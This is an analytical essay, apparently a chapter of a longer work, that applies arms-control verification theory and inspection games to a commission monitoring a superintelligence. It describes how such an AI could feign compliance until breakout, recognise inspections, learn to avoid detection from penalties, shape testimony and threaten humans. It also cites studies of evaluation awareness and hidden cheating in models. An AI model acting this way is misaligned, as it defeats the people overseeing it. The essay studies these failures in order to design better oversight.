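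An older IAEA text, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, said that detection time should roughly match conversion time. This leaves no time for a response. If a country could turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts in ten days, inspectors could meet the goal by discovering the theft on the day the parts were ready. The safety margin comes from the agency's pessimistic estimates of conversion time. The agency assumes that the country already has every facility it needs, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb, and it excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

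The commission could copy this pessimism by assuming that the AI has already finished and tested its plans for breaking out, so that only construction remains. It shouldn't copy the agency's practice of accepting longer detection times in a country where it has found no undeclared material or activities, because a patient AI could earn the same concession by behaving well until it was ready.

The significant quantity is useful because one bomb is a sensible threshold for a country that has none. Between countries that already have many bombs, the threshold is much higher. Ford suggests that China, which he estimated had 200 to 300 weapons in 2009, would not have upset the strategic balance by secretly acquiring material for 30 more, whereas one or two would matter a great deal in a country without any. He argues that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, the first hidden bomb would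 be significant immediately.

SIPRI describes a proposal to allow the superpowers far more leeway. Under a ban on producing new bomb material, monitors would have to detect secret production only if it exceeded 10% of the American stockpile over ten years, an average of 1% a year. At the time, 1% of the stockpile was about one tonne of plutonium, or 125 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Brown, who had by then left office, warned that a president who called this adequate would find himself on the front page of the *New York Times*.

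Nobody knows what the equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium would be for an AI. The best-developed proposals set limits on computing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries could check that rivals were not training AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. They describe the limit as a proxy for danger, and note that separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could cooperate on one large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Their paper is about governments checking each other, and a commission dealing with a superintelligence would have to set its threshold with even less information.

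### A radar and a germ factory

A numerical threshold also doesn't help if the verifier can't see the quantity it applies to. Two Soviet violations of 1972 treaties show how much harder some violations are to see than others.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that they would be less useful for defending the interior. The Soviet Union built one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was finished, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, credits long diplomatic pressure with getting the radar dismantled. Hafemeister calls the radar a clear-cut violation, but not a militarily significant one, because it wouldn't have helped the Soviet Union shoot down American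 missiles.

The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons but had no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale for nearly two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) gives other cases of secret programmes exposed by luck or by outsiders. Inspectors discovered most of Iraq's illegal nuclear work only after the 1991 Gulf War gave them access, and a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

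Brown's double bind worked for the radar but failed for the germ weapons, because a laboratory can be extremely dangerous without looking unusual from above. The settlement would face both kinds of violation. An unregistered power station is like the radar, and the commission could reasonably rely on satellites to find it. An engineered organism, or a plan to win over election officials, is more like the germ weapons. The AI could also make a visible danger hidden by finding a way to do the same harm with less equipment.

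### The timing rule

Nitze's requirement to catch a violation "in time" can be written as an inequality. The clock starts when the violation begins. Some time passes before the verifier learns of it, which is the detection lag. The verifier must then decide what to do, and the response must take effect. All of this has to happen before the violator gains an advantage that nobody can undo:

detection lag + decision time + response time < breakout time.

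Suppose the AI is building hidden data centres whose total capacity doubles every 30 days, and humans need 90 days to decide on a response and carry it out. The capacity would double three times before the response was complete, so the commission must find the data centres before they reach 1/8 of the decisive size. If the capacity doubled every 10 days, it would double nine times, and the commission would have to find them before they reached 1/512. In general, if the response takes R days and the violation doubles every D days, the commission must find it before it reaches 2^(−R/D) of the decisive size.

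If 4 gigawatts of hidden computing would be decisive, for example, the commission would have to notice 500 megawatts if the hidden capacity doubled every 30 days, but about 8 megawatts if it doubled every 10 days. Satellites might well find 500 megawatts, but 8 megawatts is the load of a modest data centre, and the world has many of those.

Better instruments add less warning time when a violation grows faster. An instrument that could find a violation one tenth as large would give about 3.3 more doublings of warning, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That is 100 days if the violation doubles every 30 days, but only 33 if it doubles every 10. Cutting the human response time from 90 days to 30 would gain 60 days at either rate, and the commission could then wait until a violation that doubled every 10 days had reached 1/8 of the decisive size. Against a fast violator, agreeing on the response beforehand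 is probably better than buying more satellites.

If the AI added the same capacity every day instead of repeatedly doubling it, and needed 300 days to reach the decisive size, humans who need 90 days to respond could find the violation as late as day 210, when it was 70% complete. Most arms-control experience is with violators of this slower kind, who had to pour concrete and train crews.

The detection lag also depends partly on chance. Suppose that breakout takes 200 days, the response takes 90, and inspectors come every 30 days with a 50% chance of finding the breach each time. Only the visits on days 30, 60 and 90 are early enough. The chance that at least one of them finds the breach is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 87.5%, provided that a miss on one visit doesn't make a miss on the next more likely, which a clever violator would try to bring about. How high this chance needs to be for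 deterrence depends partly on whether the violator can predict the visits.

The breakout time is the least reliable number in the rule, because humans would have to estimate what a mind more capable than theirs could do with a given head start. If they estimated 200 days and the true figure was 80, a response that took 90 days would come too late even if they detected the violation on the first day.

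### Detection lags in 2026

Two AI incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long detection currently takes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Australian government learned on 10 September of access to a Medicare portal that had occurred on 18 June, 84 days earlier.

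A violation that doubled every 30 days would grow by about a quarter in nine days and about sevenfold in 84. If it doubled every 10 days, it would nearly double in nine days and grow more than 300-fold in 84. Neither incident broke a settlement of the kind the commission would check, and two cases are far too few for an average. Both were also noticed, so the typical lag may be longer. In the timing rule, the lag ends when the party that has to respond finds out, even if someone else knew earlier.

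### After detection

"After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), by the strategist Fred Iklé, argued that people designing arms-control agreements had given too much attention to catching violations and too little to what would happen next. A government thinking of cheating will consider both whether it would be caught and how others would respond. If it expects only protests, a high chance of being caught won't deter it.

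Plenty of historical evidence supports Iklé. Thielmann observes that Germany and Japan built warships well over the limits set by the naval treaties between the world wars because the treaties had no reliable way of checking tonnage and the other parties lacked the resolve to enforce them. Better inspection alone would not have solved that problem. Half a century after Iklé, Ifft judged that the response to violations was probably still the weakest part of verification, and cited North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

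Officials have not always counted the response to a violation as part of the test. According to the Congressional Research Service, finding a treaty verifiable doesn't settle whether the United States could or would respond to a violation, and many critics in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties because they expected it to do nothing. *Verification and the New START Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, includes the difficulty of responding among the factors that decide whether verification is effective. The commission should adopt this approach, which is closer to Nitze's definition, because a settlement with a superintelligence is more likely than an arms treaty between equals to fail for lack of a response.

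If the AI could already defeat any human response, the breakout time is zero and no detection lag is short enough. By Nitze's standard, such a settlement can't be effectively verifiable, however good the satellites are. Mohseni's model led to the same conclusion.

Under this standard, humans who still have some leverage would measure violations against the point at which they would lose it. The drafters would have to prohibit the AI from approaching that point, and the commission would have to treat an approach as a significant violation even if nobody had been harmed. Humans can also respond in some ways that don't require overpowering the AI, such as refusing to open the next stage of territory, taking their hospitals off its software or no longer supplying something it wants. Withholding territory or supplies works only while the AI still wants them, and dropping its software works only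 while the hospitals can run without it.

If all of that is gone, humans might still prefer the settlement to the alternative, as in Brown's answer to the senator. They would then depend on whatever reasons of its own the AI had to keep its word. The commission could warn a town to dig its own wells, but its reports would give the AI no reason to leave the water running.

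## Scheduling inspections of a party that plans around them

If humans can still respond to a violation, the commission has to decide when to look for one. It can't send technicians to every listed school and data centre every day, and the AI will plan around any timetable it can work out. Mathematicians have studied this problem, called the inspection game, since the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating.

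### When inspections deter

Suppose a violator gains g if the inspectors miss the violation and loses l if they catch it, while a party that complies gains and loses nothing. An inspection takes place with probability p, and an inspection finds an existing violation with probability q. The inspectors therefore catch a violation with probability pq, and the violator can expect

(1 − pq) × g − pq × l.

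This is zero or less, so that violating doesn't pay, when

pq ≥ g / (g + l).

*Timely inspection and deterrence* states the same test in words. Inspections deter if the other party expects to gain less by violating the agreement than by complying. The paper adds a critical time after which detecting a violation no longer serves the agreement, much as in the timing rule above. Visits after that time should therefore not count towards p.

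If g is 1 and l is 9, the product pq must reach 0.1. If an inspection has a 50% chance of finding a violation, inspecting 20% of the time is enough. If the chance is only 5%, even constant inspection gives a product of just 0.05, so the commission needs better instruments rather than more people using the old ones.

If g is 9 and l is 1, the product must reach 0.9, so even a commission that inspects constantly has to detect nine violations in ten. A superintelligence resembles this case more than the first, because a successful breakout could give it nearly everything it wants, and humans might be able to take very little from it if they caught it trying. A motorist who parks illegally, by contrast, saves a small charge and risks a much larger fine.

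In the earlier example of visits every 30 days, the 87.5% chance of finding a breach in time deters a violator only if its gain is at most seven times its loss. Humans can lower the ratio of gain to loss by keeping something they can withhold after a breach. If the AI would forfeit future territory worth 8 in addition to its original loss of 1, the required product falls from 0.9 to 0.5. But if the AI would come out ahead even after humans had responded, l is negative and, as in Mohseni's model, no detection probability is high enough to deter it.

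### Why inspectors' incentives matter

So far p has been a number that the commission chooses once, but in practice inspectors adjust their effort to what they expect to find. George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, shows that this changes the result. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, the way she can treat the chance of rain, because police respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

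In his game, drivers speed if the police stay away, the police come if drivers speed, drivers slow down if the police come, and the police leave if drivers slow down, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, both sides act at random with particular probabilities.

The rate of violation in equilibrium is the rate that makes inspectors indifferent between inspecting and staying at home. Let c be the cost of an inspection, B the value to the inspectors of catching a violation, and x the probability that a violation is under way. An inspection is worth its cost if x × q × B is at least c, so the equilibrium rate is

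x = c / (qB).

If an inspection costs 1, finds half of all violations and earns the inspectors 40 when it succeeds, the violation rate x is 5%. The formula doesn't include the violator's penalty. If humans raised the penalty from 9 to 19 while the gain from a violation stayed at 1, the required chance of catching a violation would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Inspectors would inspect 10% of the time instead of 20%, and violations would stay at 5%. Tsebelis finds that rewarding compliance also reduces enforcement and leaves the violation rate unchanged.

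The commission's own costs and rewards do change the violation rate. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve violations. But commissioners may not want to find anything, because catching a violation might end a profitable settlement, embarrass the minister who negotiated it and start a dispute with an AI that runs the hospitals. If this reduced the value of a catch from 40 to 4, the equilibrium rate would rise from 5% to 50%, even with the same instruments and the same penalty for the AI.

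Tsebelis's result applies once behaviour has settled, and he accepts that a higher penalty can reduce violations in the short run. The result fits motorists better than a superintelligence. Police can tolerate some speeding indefinitely, but a superintelligence with a 5% chance of violating the agreement each year has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in twenty years, and humans might get no chance to adjust after the first violation. The commission therefore can't let its incentives determine how often it inspects.

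### Three inspections in ten days

A commission may also have a fixed number of inspections, which gives the other party a reason to count them. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military. An inspector might be allowed to examine a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or a fixed number of earth tremors that could be secret nuclear tests.

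In the standard version of Dresher's game, the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The other party sees each inspection as it happens and may violate once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The violator gains 1 from a missed violation and loses 1 from a caught one, and the game then ends. Let W(n, m) be the violator's expected payoff when both sides play optimally. If no inspections remain, it can violate safely, so W is 1. If enough remain to cover every period, it complies, so W is 0.

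In between, suppose that the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p. If the other party waits, it continues with W(n − 1, m − 1) after an inspection and W(n − 1, m) after none. If it violates at once, it expects (1 − p) − p. The inspector's best p makes waiting and violating equally good:

p × W(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × W(n − 1, m) = 1 − 2p.

The value of each game thus depends on the values of two shorter ones. For two days and one inspection, the shorter games have values W(1, 0) = 1 and W(1, 1) = 0. The equation becomes p = 1 − 2p, so p is 1/3 and the violator's expected payoff is also 1/3.

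Choosing the day by a fair coin toss would do worse, though it looks more natural. The other party could wait on the first day. Half the time it would see the inspection happen and could violate safely on the second day, so its expected payoff would be 1/2. Dresher's inspector reduces this risk by saving the inspection for the second day two times in three.

The general solution, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, is

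W(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

With ten days and three inspections, this is 84/176, or about 0.48. Other numbers of inspections over ten days give the following values.

| Inspections in ten days | Violator's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0 |

The violator expects some gain until the inspector can cover every day, but a large penalty can make that gain small. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Bernhard von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the expected gain for any size of penalty. With three inspections in ten days and no penalty, the violator can expect 70% of the value of a successful violation, the same as the share of days without an inspection. A penalty of one ninth of that value lowers the expected gain only to 67%, while a penalty of nine times that value lowers it to about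 4%.

Von Stengel also lets the violator act several times, with a different reward each time. In one example, a violator steals nuclear material several times, and the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other party intends or has already carried out, so a commission that may have missed something can use the same schedule as one that has missed nothing. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. A settlement with a superintelligence would probably fail that condition on the last step, when the reward is largest and humans have the least power to penalise.

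The best schedule also depends on what happens after a catch. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis study a smuggler who each day either dumps a truckload of toxic waste illegally or pays to dispose of it legally, and who continues after an inspector catches him. In one case with twenty days and a single inspection, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game, with the same number of days and inspections, that probability is 1/21.

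A commission could avoid the counting problem by giving up the fixed budget. If it drew lots every morning to inspect with a 30% chance, the AI would learn nothing about future visits from past ones. On Dresher's payoffs a violation would then be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on any day, compared with 0.48 when the AI can see a budget of three running out. The commission would need staff in reserve, because it would make more than three visits in about a third of ten-day periods. Von Stengel suggests that treaties could similarly specify an overall frequency of inspection and a public randomising device instead of a fixed number of inspections.

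### Announcing the schedule

Michael Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, showed that an inspector can do better by announcing the probabilities of inspection than by keeping them secret. He still keeps the inspection days secret. The other party can't announce its own probability of breaking the agreement, because it has already promised to comply.

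In Maschler's game, unlike Dresher's, a caught violation is bad for both sides, because the inspector would prefer that the treaty had not been violated at all. Suppose that the inspector loses 1 if he misses a violation and 1/2 if he catches one, and return to the game of two days and one inspection. Without an announcement, a violation may come on either day, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3 by von Stengel's formulas. If he commits publicly to inspecting on the first day with probability 1/3, the other party does no better by violating that day than by waiting, so it waits. It violates on the second day only if the inspection has already taken place, which has probability 1/3. The inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3, and the other party does no worse than before.

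In this version the other party complies only while inspections remain. A commission with no final day and no visible budget could do better. With g = 1, l = 9 and q = 0.5, it could announce that it will inspect on 21% of days, chosen at random. A violation would then leave the AI 0.05 worse off on average, so it would comply every day. With the same payoffs, Tsebelis's inspectors faced violations 5% of the time because they stopped inspecting whenever violations became rarer. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), concludes that this kind of leadership, in which the inspector announces its strategy first, applies naturally to inspection.

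The announcement works only if the other party believes it, and the commission will find it hard to stick to. After thirty clean years, inspections on 21% of days will look like a waste of money, and a legislature will want to cut them. Von Stengel imagines spinning a roulette wheel each day to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that the other party can verify. A legal duty to follow the result and a budget that nobody can cut would matter more than the wheel. A physical wheel would also be safer than computer-generated numbers, which the AI might predict.

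Maschler's assumption that the inspected party can't make threats is doubtful for a superintelligence. A country that announced it would cheat would lose the treaty and its reputation. An AI that humans depended on for power and medicine could threaten to cut off a city whenever a random draw called for an inspection, and might lose very little by making the threat.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they punish a party that complies. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study announced inspections that can raise false alarms and find that, under reasonable assumptions, the other party still complies. But the inspector may have to inspect more often. Suppose an inspection wrongly accuses a compliant party with probability α and the penalty is the same as for a real violation. Deterrence then requires

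p × [q(g + l) − αl] ≥ g.

With the payoffs above and no false alarms, inspecting 20% of the time is enough to deter violations. If one in ten inspections of a compliant party gives a false alarm, the figure rises to about 24%. If half of them do, an inspected party is as likely to be accused when it complies as when it violates, so no amount of inspection deters violations.

### When the other party can tell it is being inspected

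All of these schedules assume that the other party doesn't know whether an inspection is under way when it decides to violate. If it can recognise one, it can behave well until the inspectors leave.

Suppose the AI recognises nine inspections in ten and never mistakes an ordinary day for an inspection. If the commission inspects on 20 days in 100, the AI recognises 18 of the inspections and complies on those days. Inspectors are present on only 2 of the other 82 days. If they find half of the violations that occur while they are present, the AI's chance of getting caught on one of those 82 days is about 1.2%, far below the 10% needed to deter it when g is 1 and l is 9. To reach 10%, the commission would have to inspect on about 72 days in 100. If the AI recognised every inspection, the commission would have to inspect every day.

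Volkswagen showed how well a party can plan around inspections, even those of a competent regulator. American regulators tested the exhaust of new cars in laboratories, where each car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American law calls such software a defeat device. Volkswagen put it in about 11 million cars worldwide, and in the United States it worked for about six years.

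Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's software could not tell these tests from normal driving. More frequent laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because it could recognize them. Volkswagen admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its new models without an explanation.

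Some AI models can already distinguish tests from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Gemini and the humans both did better on tasks in which an AI acted as an agent, for example by browsing the web, than on plain conversations.

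Larger and newer models seem better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) examined 15 models of very different sizes and found that the internal signals distinguishing tests from real use were stronger in the larger ones. The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, more often than its earlier models had. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so many such remarks in early trials that it didn't think further testing would reveal much about the model's intentions without substantial new experiments.

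These figures come from different methods, so they don't form a single trend. Counting remarks also gives only a minimum, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may also not exploit it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found better evidence of exploitation in 2025, when they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested.

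A superintelligence would presumably be better at recognising inspections than any of these models, though nobody can measure by how much. The commission could copy the researchers in West Virginia and collect evidence from ordinary operation. Meters that run all the time give the AI no special occasion to behave well, whereas it might anticipate an unannounced school visit from a technician's train ticket or a change in her calendar. However, the AI also has unlimited time to study the meters and corrupt them.

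### Penalties that favour concealment

Catching and penalising violations can also make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose that a developer trains 1,000 variants of an AI, of which 900 are honest, 90 cheat crudely and 10 cheat subtly. Each round of checks catches 90% of the crude cheats and 10% of the subtle ones, and the developer removes those it catches. After two rounds, about 1 crude cheat and 8 subtle ones remain. The developer has removed 91% of the cheats, but the checks that caught 82% of cheats in the first round will catch only 18% in the third. The number caught will have fallen from 82 to fewer than 2, and the developer might conclude that cheating had almost ended.

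Checks remove the cheating variants that are easy to catch, so the chance of catching the remaining ones falls, even if none of them intends to hide.

Published training results show the same effect in real models. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that they had penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that when they tried to train out a deliberately planted bad behaviour by provoking it, some models instead learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so hid the behaviour better. According to the introduction to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2026 Hinton Lectures, he thinks the wider evidence shows that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Penalties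 do often reduce cheating, though, and the fall in o3's covert actions was too large to dismiss as concealment alone.

The commission's penalties would teach the superintelligence which instruments work, even though the commission wouldn't be training it. To justify a penalty, the commission would have to show its evidence, which would reveal the instrument that had detected the violation. Intelligence agencies face a similar tradeoff when they consider publishing a photograph that reveals how good their satellites are. A very capable AI would need only one penalty to learn this, whereas training takes many rounds.

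AI developers can reduce the problem by keeping some checks out of training, so that the model doesn't learn to get around them. The commission could likewise keep a few instruments secret and never use their findings for penalties. If the public instruments detected fewer violations each year and the secret ones did not, the commission would know that the AI was learning to avoid inspection. It would also know of violations that it could not mention without making the secret instruments useless.

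## Getting evidence the other party has not shaped

Inspection schedules and secret instruments do not help the commission if the AI decides what the inspectors see. The commissioners could learn most about the AI by asking it, because it would know how much electricity it had used and why it had built a tower in the desert, and could explain both better than any human engineer. But they would first have to decide when to believe an AI that knows much more than they do.

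### Deferring to an expert

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig says that he believes relativity theory without having the evidence for it, and that he may lack the mathematical ability ever to get it. He argues that such a belief is still rational if he has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for it. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. For example, he notes, a physics paper had 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig concludes that a layman who has found an expert shouldn't make up his own mind. The layman may raise an objection, but the expert has to judge whether it is a good one.

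On this view, the commission would ask the AI whether it had complied and publish the answer. But Hardwig makes an exception for an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument whatever the motive behind it. The AI has a stake in the answer to nearly every question the commission would ask. Refusing to believe it wouldn't make the commissioners any better at judging the tower themselves, so they would need another expert or some other evidence.

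In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the opinions of people qualified to rate them, their interests and their track records. The commission would face this choice if a human engineer said the tower was an undeclared power station and the AI said it was a telescope.

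The commissioners couldn't follow much of the technical argument, but Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every point and the other can't, the first probably knows more, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right. The AI would win this debate whether or not the tower was a telescope. Winning would show that it knew more than the engineer, which the commissioners already knew, but not that it was being honest with them.

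Ratings by other experts have the same weakness, since a credential mainly certifies competence, and no human is qualified to examine a superintelligence. Counting the experts on each side works only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers add no evidence beyond his word. He then proves more generally that Y's agreement with X is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A second AI that endorsed 80% of the first AI's true statements and 80% of its false ones would therefore add nothing, even though it sometimes disagreed. If it endorsed 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, its agreement would quadruple the odds that a statement was true.

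A source's interests are easier for a novice to judge. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the companies may have studied more promising drugs. But an unfavourable report from a company is still worth noticing. An admission by the AI that it had used too much electricity would be too, and it would be much stronger evidence than a denial.

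Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging an expert. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An expert who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something. The AI could easily pass this test, but a dishonest AI would have good reason to tell the truth about anything others will be able to check. Its track record is good evidence about its unchecked answers only if the checked answers are representative of them.

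The commission could get a fairer sample by choosing answers at random after the AI had given them, and then investigate those answers thoroughly. If one answer in ten was false, 30 investigations would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the AI told a single important lie among 1,000 answers, 30 investigations would have only a 3% chance of finding it.

Some philosophers doubt that even an ordinary novice can do what Goldman hopes. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for dropping the problem, and *Living with Ignorance* asks what people should do if every available expert may be biased. The commission would do better to rely less on testimony and collect evidence that the AI couldn't easily shape.

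### Watching from outside

Arms-control negotiators chose to rely on evidence the other party had not shaped because the Soviet government knew the most about Soviet missiles. The treaties of the 1970s relied on "national technical means", meaning each side's own satellites, antennas and other instruments. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's study, points out that the treaties never defined the phrase. They did forbid each side to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them.

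Krass compares two of these instruments, photographic satellites and the antennas that picked up radio signals from missile tests. To hide something from a satellite, a country would have to attack the satellite, which would be an act of aggression, or build elaborate and often unreliable camouflage. The antennas were much easier to defeat. The Soviet Union began encrypting its test signals in the mid-1970s, and no computer can break a code whose key is used only once. The SALT II treaty allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, and the two governments argued about what that meant. Satellites remained the better source because, regardless of the treaty, interfering with them was difficult and conspicuous.

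Krass thinks the Soviet Union dropped its objections to satellite photography in 1963 mainly because it wanted to use satellites too. An AI that could already observe humans in detail would gain much less from a rule protecting both sides' instruments.

Seismographs have a similar advantage, because the shock from an underground nuclear test travels through rock to instruments in other countries. But a country can weaken the shock by setting off the device in a large cavity. When American scientists did this with a small nuclear device in Mississippi salt in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. Digging a large cavity takes time, though, and satellite images may reveal the work.

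### Instruments on the other side's territory

Instruments that must be within the host's reach are harder to protect. Inspectors use tags to identify particular items and seals to show whether anyone has opened a container. American laboratories developed a clear plastic tag with tiny reflective crystals scattered through it. An inspector photographs the tag under lights from several angles and compares the pictures with new ones on the next visit. A forger would have to reproduce the random arrangement of the crystals, which is much harder than checking it.

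Many seals are less secure than they look. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that it had defeated more than 200 kinds, mostly with simple tools. A seal works only if its designer can stop the other party from forging it, which is a bad assumption when the other party is a superintelligence.

Warheads raise a further problem, because the inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the host won't reveal its design. A detector good enough to recognise a warhead would also record secrets. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on detectors with an "information barrier", electronics that reduce the measurements to a red or green light. The host has to trust that the device contains no hidden memory, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the green light. One remedy is to build many identical devices and let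 each side choose some at random to take apart. But the inspector can't take home and examine a device that has measured a warhead.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that an object is a real nuclear warhead without recording its secret design. The inspector sends neutrons through the object into an array of detectors that contain no electronics. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with extra counts, chosen so that a real warhead brings every detector to the same total. If the total is 1,000 and a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through at one spot, the host loads 700 there. If the object is real, the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design.

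A cheating host could load the detectors with counts that suited a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set to use on the object and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A host with a fake gets through each round at most half the time, so five rounds catch it with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. Researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes. The inspector still has to trust the reference warhead, the detectors and the coin, but that is far less to trust than a computer full of unexamined code.

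### Iran since 2025

These instruments matter most when inspectors can use them without interruption. The IAEA maintains what it calls "continuity of knowledge". Once inspectors have measured nuclear material, cameras, seals and regular visits show that nobody has moved it, so the inspectors don't have to measure everything again. If there is a gap in the record, the agency has to repeat the measurements, and sometimes it can't.

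In June 2022 Iran removed equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had used to monitor Iran's obligations under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making, and reported that it would not be able to restore that knowledge (IAEA 2025).

A larger break began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks nine days later, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran's stock on the day the attacks began included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The agency defines a significant quantity as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so this uranium amounted to about ten. By June 2026 the agency could not report the stock's size, composition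 or whereabouts.

The agency could still use commercial satellite images, and in February 2026 it told Iran that they showed regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran refused the agency's request to look inside. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan. It had planned to inspect the plant on the day the bombing began, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

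The deadlock continued into November 2026. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, and inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other facility. In a 13 November report, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency said it couldn't conclude that there had been "no diversion of declared nuclear material". The gap had lasted 17 months, whereas the agency's conversion time for enriched uranium in this form is one to three weeks. That figure assumes working facilities, and Iran's may have been destroyed.

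The loss of evidence doesn't show that Iran has diverted anything. The United States and Israel had attacked the country again in February 2026, and Iran accused them of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. A government that feared another attack would have reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wanted a bomb. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States had already argued in September that there was no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out, and that Iran couldn't suspend its obligations.

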